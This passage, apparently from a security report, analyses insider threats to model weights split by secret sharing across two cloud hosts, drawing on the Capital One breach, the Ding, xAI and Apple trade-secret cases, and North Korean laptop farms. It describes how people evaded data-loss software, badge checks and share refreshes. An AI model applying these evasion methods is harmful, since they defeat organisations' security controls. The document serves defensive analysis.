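The remaining explanation is that Thompson used expertise any skilled AWS user could have. Her lawyers went further and told the court that "anyone with a proxy scanner" could have found and entered the servers. Lasnik called this their most compelling argument but let the charges go ahead because she had gone on to use credentials that weren't hers.

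The breach took some skill. Thompson built her own scanner and, according to prosecutors, spent hundreds of hours on the scheme. Her lawyers had a reason to make the breach sound easy, since they wanted to compare the servers to a public web page.

Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, gives the strongest support for the view that the attack took rare knowledge. He told Krebs on Security that operating a service within AWS requires "a lot of specialized knowledge", and that someone without it wouldn't find SSRF in any critical configuration guide. An attacker has to understand how rented servers work, how AWS manages permissions and how one service proves its identity to another.

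Johnson was describing what AWS's customers have to learn and explaining why banks leave such faults open. He wasn't arguing that Thompson's old job was essential, and he called the problem "common and well-known", so his view is compatible with Amazon's. Most programmers lacked this specialised knowledge, but it wasn't confidential, and many engineers who had never worked for Amazon used the same services every day.

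In what they published, prosecutors mostly did not present Thompson as an insider who misused what she had learned. Martini mentions the cloud job because her résumé helped prove that the GitHub account was hers. The scheme described in the 2021 indictment relies on the customers' own credentials and misconfigured firewalls. After the verdict, Nick Brown, the US attorney in Seattle, spoke of her "hacking skills", and the press release called her a former Seattle tech worker. Judge Forrest mentions the S3 job as background in the opinion but draws no conclusion from it.

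The testimony that Cassidy reports supports the same conclusion. Steve Schuster, who led incident response at AWS, told the jury that Capital One was responsible for the fault. Michael Fisk, the bank's deputy security chief, admitted the misconfiguration. Tim Carstens, a friend who had met Thompson online when she was a teenager, described her as one of the more capable members of a talented group of programmers. She evidently had much of her skill long before Amazon hired her.

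Thompson's job at AWS may still have made a difference. A year working on S3 would have taught her a good deal about how AWS works, and she might not have thought of the scan without it. Newman (2019), in *Everything We Know About the Capital One Hacking Case So Far*, reports that her old role gave her no insider access, but it is harder to establish whether it gave her an idea. She most likely used public knowledge, which the job may have helped her learn.

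A single case also can't show that former cloud employees are more dangerous than other skilled people. That would take a comparison of how often each group attacks cloud customers, and nobody seems to have published one. Strangers attack cloud customers too. In 2018, hackers got into Tesla's AWS account and used it to mine cryptocurrency after finding an administration console with no password, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack*.

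### The case applied to a split model

The breach gives the owner of a split model good evidence that a former insider can use expertise in a platform to attack many of its customers years after leaving. Better offboarding at Amazon would not have prevented it. A cooling-off period would not have either, since Thompson had been gone for more than two years and had no new employer.

The case also shows that A1, the set of people able to read host 1's share, can include people who are not on any staff list. While the firewall was misconfigured, anyone on the internet who knew the technique and found the address could get credentials from Capital One's own server and read its files. If an owner made this mistake at both hosts, all of those people would be in both A1 and A2, even if no engineer had ever moved between the two companies.

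Suppose the chance of such a fault is 1% at each host (an invented figure). If the faults are independent, the chance of having both is 1 in 10,000. If one team sets up both halves with the same firewall and the same habits about permissions, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. Having different people administer each half would also reduce this risk.

Thompson attacked the customers of a single provider, so her case offers little direct evidence about collusion between two. But it shows the danger of keeping both shares with the same provider, even in separate accounts. Liu and colleagues reject that arrangement because of malicious employees, but Thompson no longer worked for AWS when she got into its customers' accounts. A scan like hers could have found both halves of a model in one night, so refreshing the shares weekly would not have helped.

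Using two different clouds would have given better protection against her. In 2019 Google's metadata service already required extra identifying information with each request, so a scanner built for AWS would probably have failed there unless she adapted it. This is some evidence that technical differences between hosts help keep them independent, in addition to separate ownership and staff. The protection is weaker against someone who knows both platforms well, such as many engineers who have worked at two cloud companies.

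The owner can also undo the separation by giving one machine access to both clouds. A company that runs a model across two clouds may well have a control server that starts and updates both halves, with credentials for each. If that server had Capital One's two faults and its role could read the stored login for the other cloud, a thief could get both shares by breaking into that server alone.

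## Knowledge and documents taken to the next employer

Paige Thompson seems to have left AWS with a good understanding of the cloud but no files or passwords that helped her. Other departing staff may take more. The things they take are of four kinds, which differ in how long they stay useful and what the old employer can do about them.

| What the mover carries | How long it stays useful | Can the old employer cancel it? | US trade-secret law |
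|---|---|---|---|
| General skill, such as knowing how cloud storage works | Decades | No | Workers may use it anywhere |
| Knowledge of one system's design | Until the host rebuilds the system, often years | Only by rebuilding | Covers it if it is confidential and commercially valuable |
| Knowledge of specific weaknesses and exceptions | Until somebody fixes them | Yes, if the host knows about them | Probably covers it, but a lawsuit would be awkward |
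| Copied files | A share until the next refresh, a document while it stays accurate | A share yes, a document no | Covers them most clearly |

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is unlawful to acquire such a secret by improper means or to disclose or use it without consent, but it is lawful to remember it.

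In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's supreme court held that a memorised client list can be a trade secret just as a written one can. The case involved insurance agents who had left their firm and approached its clients, relying partly on memory. An engineer in Seattle who rebuilds a confidential AWS design from memory at another cloud company could therefore be as liable as one who kept the diagrams.

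Secrets are often hard to tell from ordinary skill. Apple claimed a great deal as secret when it sued OpenAI in July 2026. Its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) includes "negative know-how" among the secrets, meaning what its engineers learned from approaches that failed. An engineer who steers a new team away from a battery design that failed at Apple may be using that secret or just drawing on experience.

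Apple also claims its project assignments and personnel information as secrets, because a competitor could use them to choose whom to recruit. A thief could use the same kind of information about a host's staff to find the person who approves access to a share.

It is awkward for a cloud provider to sue over security weaknesses that a former employee remembers, because the owner of a secret has to tell the court what it is. Cult of Mac reports that Apple objected to describing its secrets in detail in a public filing because that would make them public. Courts can seal such descriptions, but a provider that sued over a security hole would still be admitting that the hole existed, so it would do better to fix it.

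### Inevitable disclosure

A trade-secret lawsuit normally needs evidence that somebody took, used or threatened to use a secret. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can block a move without such evidence if the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee couldn't help using what they know.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager who knew its pricing and marketing plans, accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. A federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months. The court compared him to a player who joins the opposing team with the playbook in hand. Its decision was based partly on doubts about his honesty, not only on what he knew.

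California's courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeals court refused to stop a sales executive from working for a rival lock maker, reasoning that the doctrine would give employers a non-compete that the worker had never signed. A trial court in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, rejected it in 1999, and Maryland's highest court did so in 2004. Illinois accepts it, and courts in New Jersey, where CoreWeave is based, have applied a version of it.

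A judge can't use the federal statute to forbid someone to take a job, but can use it to set conditions on the job. Those conditions must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

Even where courts accept the doctrine, it fits a split secret poorly. Redmond's knowledge would have helped Quaker sell drinks, so he would have been tempted to use it every day. An engineer who remembers how host 1 stores its customers' data has no such use for that knowledge at host 2, because host 2's business doesn't involve reading host 1's storage. The model owner should worry about deliberate misuse, which the new job doesn't make inevitable.

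### The argument from Kerckhoffs's principle

Some security engineers would reply that it shouldn't matter what movers remember. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that an army's cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and the army can change the key. Cryptographers have mostly followed this principle since. Applied to a split model, the argument goes:

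1. Secret sharing hides the weights from anyone who has one share, however much they know about the system.
2. A mover can remember the system but can't memorise a share.
3. So what a mover remembers can't expose the weights.

Step 1 is a theorem. Let K be everything a mover remembers about host 1, including its software, its refresh schedule and the number q. As long as K is independent of the random draw *a*,

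Pr[s = x | b = v, K] = Pr[s = x | K] for all x and v.

Someone who already knows K learns nothing more about the weight by reading host 2's share. For example, a mover who remembers that most weights lie between 40 and 60 has better odds of guessing 42 than an outsider, but reading host 2's share, 25, doesn't improve those odds.

Step 2 is true of an 8-terabyte share but false of a 32-byte seed from which host 1 might generate it, because a person could memorise the seed. Bitcoin wallets commonly encode a 32-byte secret as 24 ordinary words, which some owners memorise.

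The argument goes wrong at step 3 because the theorem covers only what a mover can work out from K and one share. It doesn't cover someone who uses K to break into host 1 and read the other share.

### What the design leaves out

Real systems differ from their designs. An engineer may have opened a firewall for a weekend migration and never closed it. A monitoring tool may save a server's memory whenever a program crashes and send the file to a folder that a hundred people can read. If the program was computing with a share when it crashed, the file contains part of that share.

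In 2023, after hackers used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read US officials' email, the company suggested that the key had leaked through a crash file moved to a less protected network. Microsoft later said it had never found a crash file containing the key, so the explanation remains unproved. But its engineers evidently thought it realistic that a closely guarded key had ended up somewhere the design didn't allow.

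The people who run a system learn about such exceptions by working around them. Many of these exceptions are undocumented, so the host may not be able to list what a departing staff member knows, let alone make that knowledge useless.

Knowledge of ordinary arrangements also makes an attack cheaper. Suppose a thief needs to deceive someone who can approve access to the share, and that 10 of a host's 2,000 engineers can do so. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A thief who picks engineers at random will approach, on average,

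(2,000 + 1) / (10 + 1) ≈ 182

people before reaching an approver. If each approach has a 2% chance of causing somebody to alert the security team, a thief who makes 182 approaches goes unreported only about 2.5% of the time. A former employee who remembers one approver's name needs a single approach and goes unreported 98% of the time. The name reveals nothing about the share. The real advantage is probably smaller, since an outsider can narrow the list by reading job titles on LinkedIn.

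This knowledge goes out of date, but slowly. If a mover remembers m exceptions and the host happens to fix each one with probability c every month, the chance that at least one survives after n months is

1 − (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)ᵐ.

If someone remembers ten exceptions and each has a 10% chance of being fixed each month (also an invented figure), the chance that at least one is still open is about 96% after one year and 56% after two. A six-month gap between jobs would therefore do little to stop someone who remembers many weaknesses. Finding and fixing the weaknesses works better, and it also protects against attackers who never worked there.

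Every exception to Kerckhoffs's principle is arguably a fault that a host following the principle would not have. The principle is therefore a good standard, but it doesn't describe any particular host well. An owner could test how closely a host follows it by hiring outside testers, telling them everything a recent leaver would know, and seeing whether they can reach the share.

The principle also suits controls that block access better than controls that detect misuse. Revoking a login works just as well when the leaver knows it will happen, but a check for copied files works less well if the leaver knows which transfers the employer logs and how far back anyone looks. Random checks partly solve this problem, because a leaver who knows that the security team inspects one departure in five still can't tell whether theirs will be inspected.

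### What companies learn by hiring

Economists and management researchers have mostly used patents to study how much a company learns from the people it hires. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones and used patent citations to trace whether the new employer built on their earlier knowledge. The new employer was more likely to do so if it relied less on its own past technology, if the engineer's expertise was very different from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its core areas.

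By this account, a young neocloud that hires from a hyperscaler should learn more than another hyperscaler would, good security practice included.

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compared how often inventors' earlier patents were cited before and after the inventors changed employers, using similar patents by people who hadn't moved as a control. After hiring an inventor, a company cited that person's earlier patents about 219% more. Almost half of the increase came from the inventors citing their own work, and that share fell surprisingly little over time.

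If operational knowledge follows the same pattern, much of what host 2 knows about host 1's weak points stays in the heads of the people who came from there. But patents are a poor proxy because they are public and describe inventions, while the knowledge that matters here is secret and concerns details such as which backup folder nobody checks. New colleagues also have good reasons to ask about an invention but few to ask about a competitor's backup folders. These studies show that hiring transfers technical knowledge, but they provide very little evidence of how often it transfers knowledge of security weaknesses.

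### When leavers copy files

CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of cases of employees who harmed their employers. In *Insider Threat Control* (2011), Hanley and Montelibano report that many of those who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommend searching email logs for large transfers to outside addresses in that period.

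The cases come largely from prosecutions, and employers look hardest at people who have just resigned, so the pattern of copying files shortly before leaving may partly reflect where employers looked. Copying can also start much earlier, as it did with Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's AI files more than a year before he resigned.

The 30-day pattern is fairly good news for a host's share. If shares are refreshed weekly, one copied three weeks before an employee's last day is useless before the next job starts. Refreshing doesn't protect documents, and a network diagram copied the same week could help a thief for years.

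Copying documents appears to be common. In a 2013 survey of 3,317 workers in six countries by the security company Symantec and the Ponemon Institute, half of those who had left a job in the previous year said they had kept confidential data. Symantec sold software to prevent this, and the survey counted things like customer lists and presentations, so the result doesn't mean that half of all cloud engineers would take a share. The earlier estimate for two hosts assumed that one mover in a hundred had copied the share, and no survey seems to give a better figure.

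### xAI against Xuechen Li

Recent lawsuits between technology companies give more detail about what staff allegedly take when they change employers. The lawsuits are about AI models and consumer devices, and none concerns a host's share of a split secret. Most of the people involved were engineers who built products, not staff who ran servers for customers.

Elon Musk's company xAI (renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to KQED) sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Li sold about $7 million in xAI shares three days before he suddenly quit. xAI alleges that he took secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to bring to OpenAI.

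The main publicly known evidence is a written admission that xAI says Li made with a criminal lawyer present. xAI says he also admitted trying to cover his tracks. The admission would be strong evidence if the document is as xAI describes it. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer accepted at a hearing that the judge would issue a restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

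Judge Rita Lin issued the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days and barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. It was due to expire on October 7, 2025 unless the court extended it. No ruling on whether Li is liable seems to be public.

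Lin briefly kept an engineer out of a competitor's business, which California normally doesn't let employers do. Her ban would have ended once the files were gone, even though Li would still have remembered much of what was in them.

### xAI against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead points to eight employees who left for it at around the same time.

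xAI's allegations about the eight varied widely. According to extracts from Lin's ruling in techyes' *Openai elon musk xai trade secrets lawsuit*, two had kept work chats on their devices, and two had "simply left xAI for OpenAI". xAI alleged that another had tried and failed to get its information on hiring and "datacenter optimization" after starting at OpenAI. That allegation is the closest to the problem of staff moving between two hosts, since it concerns infrastructure and an attempt to use old access from a new job.

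xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15, 2026, this time without permission to amend. Asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Lin's decisions concern OpenAI's own conduct and leave open whether any of the eight took secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI never alleged that OpenAI had received or used the stolen material. A model owner would face the same difficulty if an engineer brought one host's share to another host. The owner might have a good case against the engineer but none against the new employer.

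### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit is broader. It names two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, along with OpenAI and io Products, a device company that OpenAI acquired. Liu was a senior electrical engineer, and Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left in January 2026. It says he found on about February 9 that an unknown bug still let him open Apple's network storage, and that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that Tan asked job candidates about secret projects by code name and told them to bring actual parts to interviews.

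Tan and his colleagues also allegedly gave recruits a "Need to Know" Apple document on how the company handles departures, including its security checks. According to Apple, they advised recruits to hide where they were going so that they would keep their access through the usual two weeks' notice instead of being removed at once. If this is true, OpenAI was teaching recruits how to get past Apple's offboarding, and a host would have reason to fear the same from a competitor that hires its staff.

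In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, so it has accused only a small minority of them. Hiring Apple's former staff was legal in California, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), but taking and using confidential documents would be a problem for OpenAI.

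OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it blames Apple for often failing to close departing employees' access, and publishes messages in which Apple staff asked Liu for help after he had left. On March 5, six weeks after his last day, a former colleague asked him how one component got its power. Within about 12 minutes, Liu named the folder with the right diagram and the people to contact.

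Apple alleges that Liu had been using its storage in the weeks before he answered, so he may have looked the answer up. If he answered from memory, his answer shows how long an engineer can remember where things are and whom to ask. The messages show that some Apple staff welcomed his help (one called the March exchange "highly irregular"), but the messages don't explain the downloads.

They also show that information nearly moved the other way. A few days after leaving, Liu warned an Apple colleague, who was copying files from his iCloud account on a laptop, that messages about his new company might appear there. A personal account signed in at both workplaces can unintentionally link two employers.

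The experts disagree about the forensic evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a trade-secret file in March. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform, but this finding does not cover other uses. Judge Edward Davila declined to choose between the experts on whether anyone had deleted evidence, but ordered OpenAI to produce some records quickly.

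OpenAI now makes a similar accusation against Apple. In October it told the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple said it couldn't find any such information.

On October 16, 2026, Davila approved an agreement in which the defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the devices and accounts that hold it. No court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI won't meet in court until July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026).

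Apple's lawyers first wrote to OpenAI about former staff on February 23, so it took almost eight months to agree on that inspection. An owner who refreshed two hosts' shares every week would have replaced them 33 times in that time. A lawsuit may deter people from taking documents and can recover some of them, but it is far too slow to stop someone from combining a copied share with the other host's share.

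## Working for two organisations at once

Concurrent employment means working for two organisations during the same period. It is often hidden, such as when a remote engineer has two full-time jobs and tells neither employer. It can also be open, such as when a senior engineer advises a start-up with their employer's permission. Some founders stay on an employer's payroll while they build their own company, and disclose the company only when they resign.

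Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, generally forbids anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. It doesn't cover ordinary engineers, who are more likely than directors to have an administrator login. It doesn't cover suppliers' staff either, so a chip maker's support engineer could openly service machines at two competing cloud providers.

### Why two jobs are worse than a move

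When an engineer leaves host 1 for another host, host 1 can close their accounts on their last day. Someone who works at both hosts has no last day, so both sets of credentials stay valid and nothing prompts either host to revoke them. They also keep learning about changes at host 1, while the knowledge of someone who has left goes out of date.

Refreshing the shares also stops working. Let g be the time between a person's last login at host 1 and their first at host 2, and let E be the length of an epoch, the period between two refreshes. If the move could fall at any point in the refresh schedule, the chance that both logins fall in the same epoch is

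max(0, 1 − g/E).

For a mover with a 30-day gap, the chance is about 92% with yearly refreshes and zero with weekly ones. Someone who holds both jobs at once can log in at both hosts on the same afternoon, so the gap g is close to zero and the chance is close to 100% for any practical refresh interval E.

Very frequent refreshes wouldn't help much, because the thief can copy the model in pieces. If the hosts refreshed the shares every hour, a person copying at 1 gigabit per second could take the same 6% of both 8-terabyte shares, add the two pieces to recover that part of the model, and start on the next part after the refresh. Refreshing doesn't change the weights, so the thief would have all of them after about 18 hours.

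### Linwei Ding's two lives

The best-documented case of a cloud provider's engineer with a second job is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers, which it uses itself and rents to cloud customers. According to the Department of Justice's 2025 indictment, he signed an agreement not to do other work directly related to Google's business.

The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), based on his trial, describes how he built a second career in China. A recruiter introduced him to several companies there, and in May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On May 21 he uploaded 129 files of notes on his work at Google to a personal account. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and he accepted.

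Rongshu hired a chief technology officer who was secretly still working at Google. The company promoted systems for federated learning, which trains an AI model on data held in several places without gathering it in one place.

That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. His reply overstates what trade-secret law allows, and he was still working at Google when he gave it.

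Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He resigned from Rongshu in April 2023. By May 30 he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. Google's data centres use the same type of software.

Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference. Prosecutors said he had set up the vice-president's email address himself. MiraclePlus took 7% of his company, Zhisuan, in exchange for its investment. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would copy and upgrade Google's computing platform.

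For most of the year to December 2023, Ding worked for both Google and one of the two start-ups. If Google and the start-up had each held a share of the same model, and both jobs had given him access, even weekly refreshes would have left him dozens of epochs in which to read both shares. But he took design documents, and nothing in the case suggests that he could read customers' data at Google or that either start-up stored anyone's share.

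### How Google missed the copying

Google used software to detect confidential files leaving its network. Ding got around it by copying text and screenshots into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the software used to recognise sensitive files. The uploads went on for almost a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

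Google had logs of what he had done, but its upload and download monitor alone records six million events a day, according to The Wire China.

Google also had a system that should have exposed Ding's travel by alerting the security team when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Ding gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at his office on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023, while Ding was in China, but no alert followed. The intern testified that staff often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring them to come to the office. The attendance rule had apparently made the badge data less reliable for the security check.

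That week, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account, some with information about employees, and suspected that he might be about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8, when it was one in the morning in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

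According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the engineer downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after signing that statement.

Around December 29, Google learned of his presentation in Beijing from an outside tip. It cut off his network access within about an hour and then found the earlier uploads in its logs. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

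A former defence official told The Wire China that Google's handling of the threat was "horrific". That seems a little harsh about the copying, since Ding designed his method to get past the software. The criticism is fairer about the December interview, because Google could have searched his older uploads then instead of three weeks later.

### The trial, the sentence and the sanctions

Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied the notes for his own reference. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," Grant Fondo, one of the lawyers, told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened the notes again after uploading them. The defence also disputed that the notes were secrets, since more than 160,000 Google employees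 could open many of the 105 documents at issue and some of the contents had appeared in patents.

Prosecutors replied that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical detail, and that the files would let him skip large parts of the design work. On January 29, 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

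Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20. They required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, and the evidence for that came from late 2023, months after the uploads. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that this evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he upheld the trade-secret counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

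On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

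He argued that he never used the files, but this defence failed because the statute makes it a crime to take a trade secret intending to profit from it, even if no profit follows. The owner of a split model should be just as strict, because a person who holds both shares has broken the non-collusion assumption even if they never add them together.

In October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus's management company and on three related investment entities. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt, but that the sanctions don't freeze the entities' assets. Beijing objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Penalties like these could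 make investors ask founders harder questions about their current jobs, though probably only in cases that a government considers important.

### Hidden jobs elsewhere in technology

Ding's second jobs came to light because he advertised one of them, whereas a former employer exposed Soham Parekh, an engineer in India. In July 2025 Suhail Doshi, the founder of the AI company Playground, warned on X that Parekh was working for three or four start-ups at once. Doshi said he had fired Parekh a year earlier, in his first week on the job. Other founders replied that they had hired him too, and at least one was still employing him. Parekh then admitted in an interview that he had held several jobs at once since 2022, and said he had needed the money.

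Nobody seems to have accused Parekh of passing one company's data to another. His case matters because the founders found out about his other jobs by comparing names in public. Each had seen only an engineer who interviewed well and then made a lot of excuses.

In 2022 Rishad Premji, the chairman of the large Indian technology services company Wipro, said the company had found 300 employees who were also working for competitors. Wipro runs computer systems for other businesses, so it is more like a cloud provider than the start-ups that employed Parekh, but Premji didn't say what access these employees had.

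North Korea runs much bigger schemes, in which its IT workers apply for remote jobs under borrowed or stolen American names and the pay goes to the government. A helper in the United States receives the work laptops, keeps them running at home and lets the workers control them from abroad. The Department of Justice calls such a house a laptop farm.

- Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona. According to the department, her scheme got workers into 309 US companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in July 2025.
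- In June 2025 the department described another scheme that had reached more than 100 US companies with the identities of over 80 people.
- In November 2025 it announced guilty pleas from five people whose help had affected more than 136 US companies.
- Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, of Maryland, got jobs at 13 US companies under his own name between 2021 and 2024 and let a man in China do much of the work.

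These totals count employers reached and may overlap, so adding them could count some employers twice. Most of the jobs were in software development, and there was no sign that the workers could read a cloud customer's share.

Still, a laptop farm shared by two hosts is worrying. If both had sent laptops to Chapman's house under different names, their staff lists would have shown no overlap, even though one person could use both machines. Cloud companies are targets too. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had also caught one already working for it as a systems administrator through an outside contractor. Amazon said that person hadn't accessed anything significant.

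### Has anyone done this at two cloud hosts?

There seems to be no public case of one person having privileged access at two cloud hosts at the same time. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because each host would see an authorised employee logging in normally. Hidden second jobs mostly come to light when the work suffers or somebody talks.

It is probably rare, though. Suppose 50 people at each host can get access to the share, 2% of them have a hidden second technical job, 1% of those jobs are at the other host and 10% of those come with equivalent access. All of these are invented figures. The expected number of people with access at both hosts at any one time is then

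100 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.002,

or about a 1 in 500 chance that there is one. The earlier estimate for people who change jobs was 0.6 over four years, but nearly all of those would have needed to copy the first share before leaving. Someone with both jobs doesn't need to have planned anything. As with movers, the arithmetic leaves out thieves who choose their employers on purpose.

### What one employer can check

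Most large technology companies ask staff to declare outside work, and Google's agreement with Ding also forbade outside work that competed with its business. Declaring outside work helps reveal conflicts that honest employees hadn't noticed. The requirement does little to stop employees who are willing to lie, but it makes them easier to dismiss once someone finds out.

Payroll records can reveal a second job directly. In the United States, the credit bureau Equifax sells access to a database of job and salary records from many employers' payroll systems. In 2022 Equifax reportedly used it to check its own staff for second jobs and fired 24 people. The check misses contractors, unpaid founders, jobs under another name and most employers abroad. It would not have found Ding's job at Rongshu.

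Device checks are better at catching people who lie about their identity or location than people who work two jobs. Amazon noticed its North Korean administrator partly because keystrokes from a laptop in Arizona took over 110 milliseconds to arrive, instead of the expected few tens of milliseconds. KnowBe4, a security training company that hired a North Korean worker in 2024, detected malware on the worker's new laptop and isolated the machine within about 25 minutes. An engineer working from home on two employers' laptops gives neither employer similar signs to detect.

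Requiring people to work on site would make it harder to hold two full-time jobs only if the hosts are far apart or the shifts overlap. Liu and colleagues propose putting both datacentres on one city block, which would let a guard work days in one building and nights in the other unless somebody checks that nobody works at both.

### Comparing staff lists

Two rival hosts could find anyone who works for both by comparing their lists of people with access, but they have several reasons to refuse. Privacy law in Europe and California covers employees' data. Competition lawyers dislike rivals exchanging information about their workers. A list of the people who can read a valuable share would be useful to recruiters and even more useful to thieves. Each host would also learn who holds the other share, which Li and Zhang advise the owner to conceal.

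Scrambling the lists with a standard hash function, which turns each entry into a fixed string of characters, isn't enough to hide the entries. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so either host could hash them all and match the results against the other's list.

Cryptographers have a better method, called private set intersection. In one version, both hosts use a public function H to turn an employee's identity number x into a number modulo a large prime p. Host 1 picks a secret exponent α and host 2 picks β. Each raises its own entries to its own exponent and sends them to the other, which applies the second exponent. The order makes no difference:

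(H(x)^α)^β = (H(x)^β)^α mod p.

The two hosts therefore get the same final number for an employee on both lists. For example, let p = 23, H(x) = 4, α = 3 and β = 5. Host 1 sends 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23, and host 2 raises that to the fifth power to get 3 modulo 23. Host 2 sends 4⁵ = 1,024, which is 12 modulo 23, and host 1 cubes that and also gets 3. With a properly chosen large prime, neither host can recover the other's unmatched names.

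The hosts could go further and learn only how many people match. If both hosts are well run, that number should be zero, in which case no one's name is revealed.

If the hosts mustn't know about each other, the owner could give both the same secret key. Each host would use the key to scramble its list, then send the result to an outside auditor who doesn't have the key. The auditor would see matches but no names. The auditor shouldn't share the scrambled lists with the owner, who could use the key to recover names by trying every identity number.

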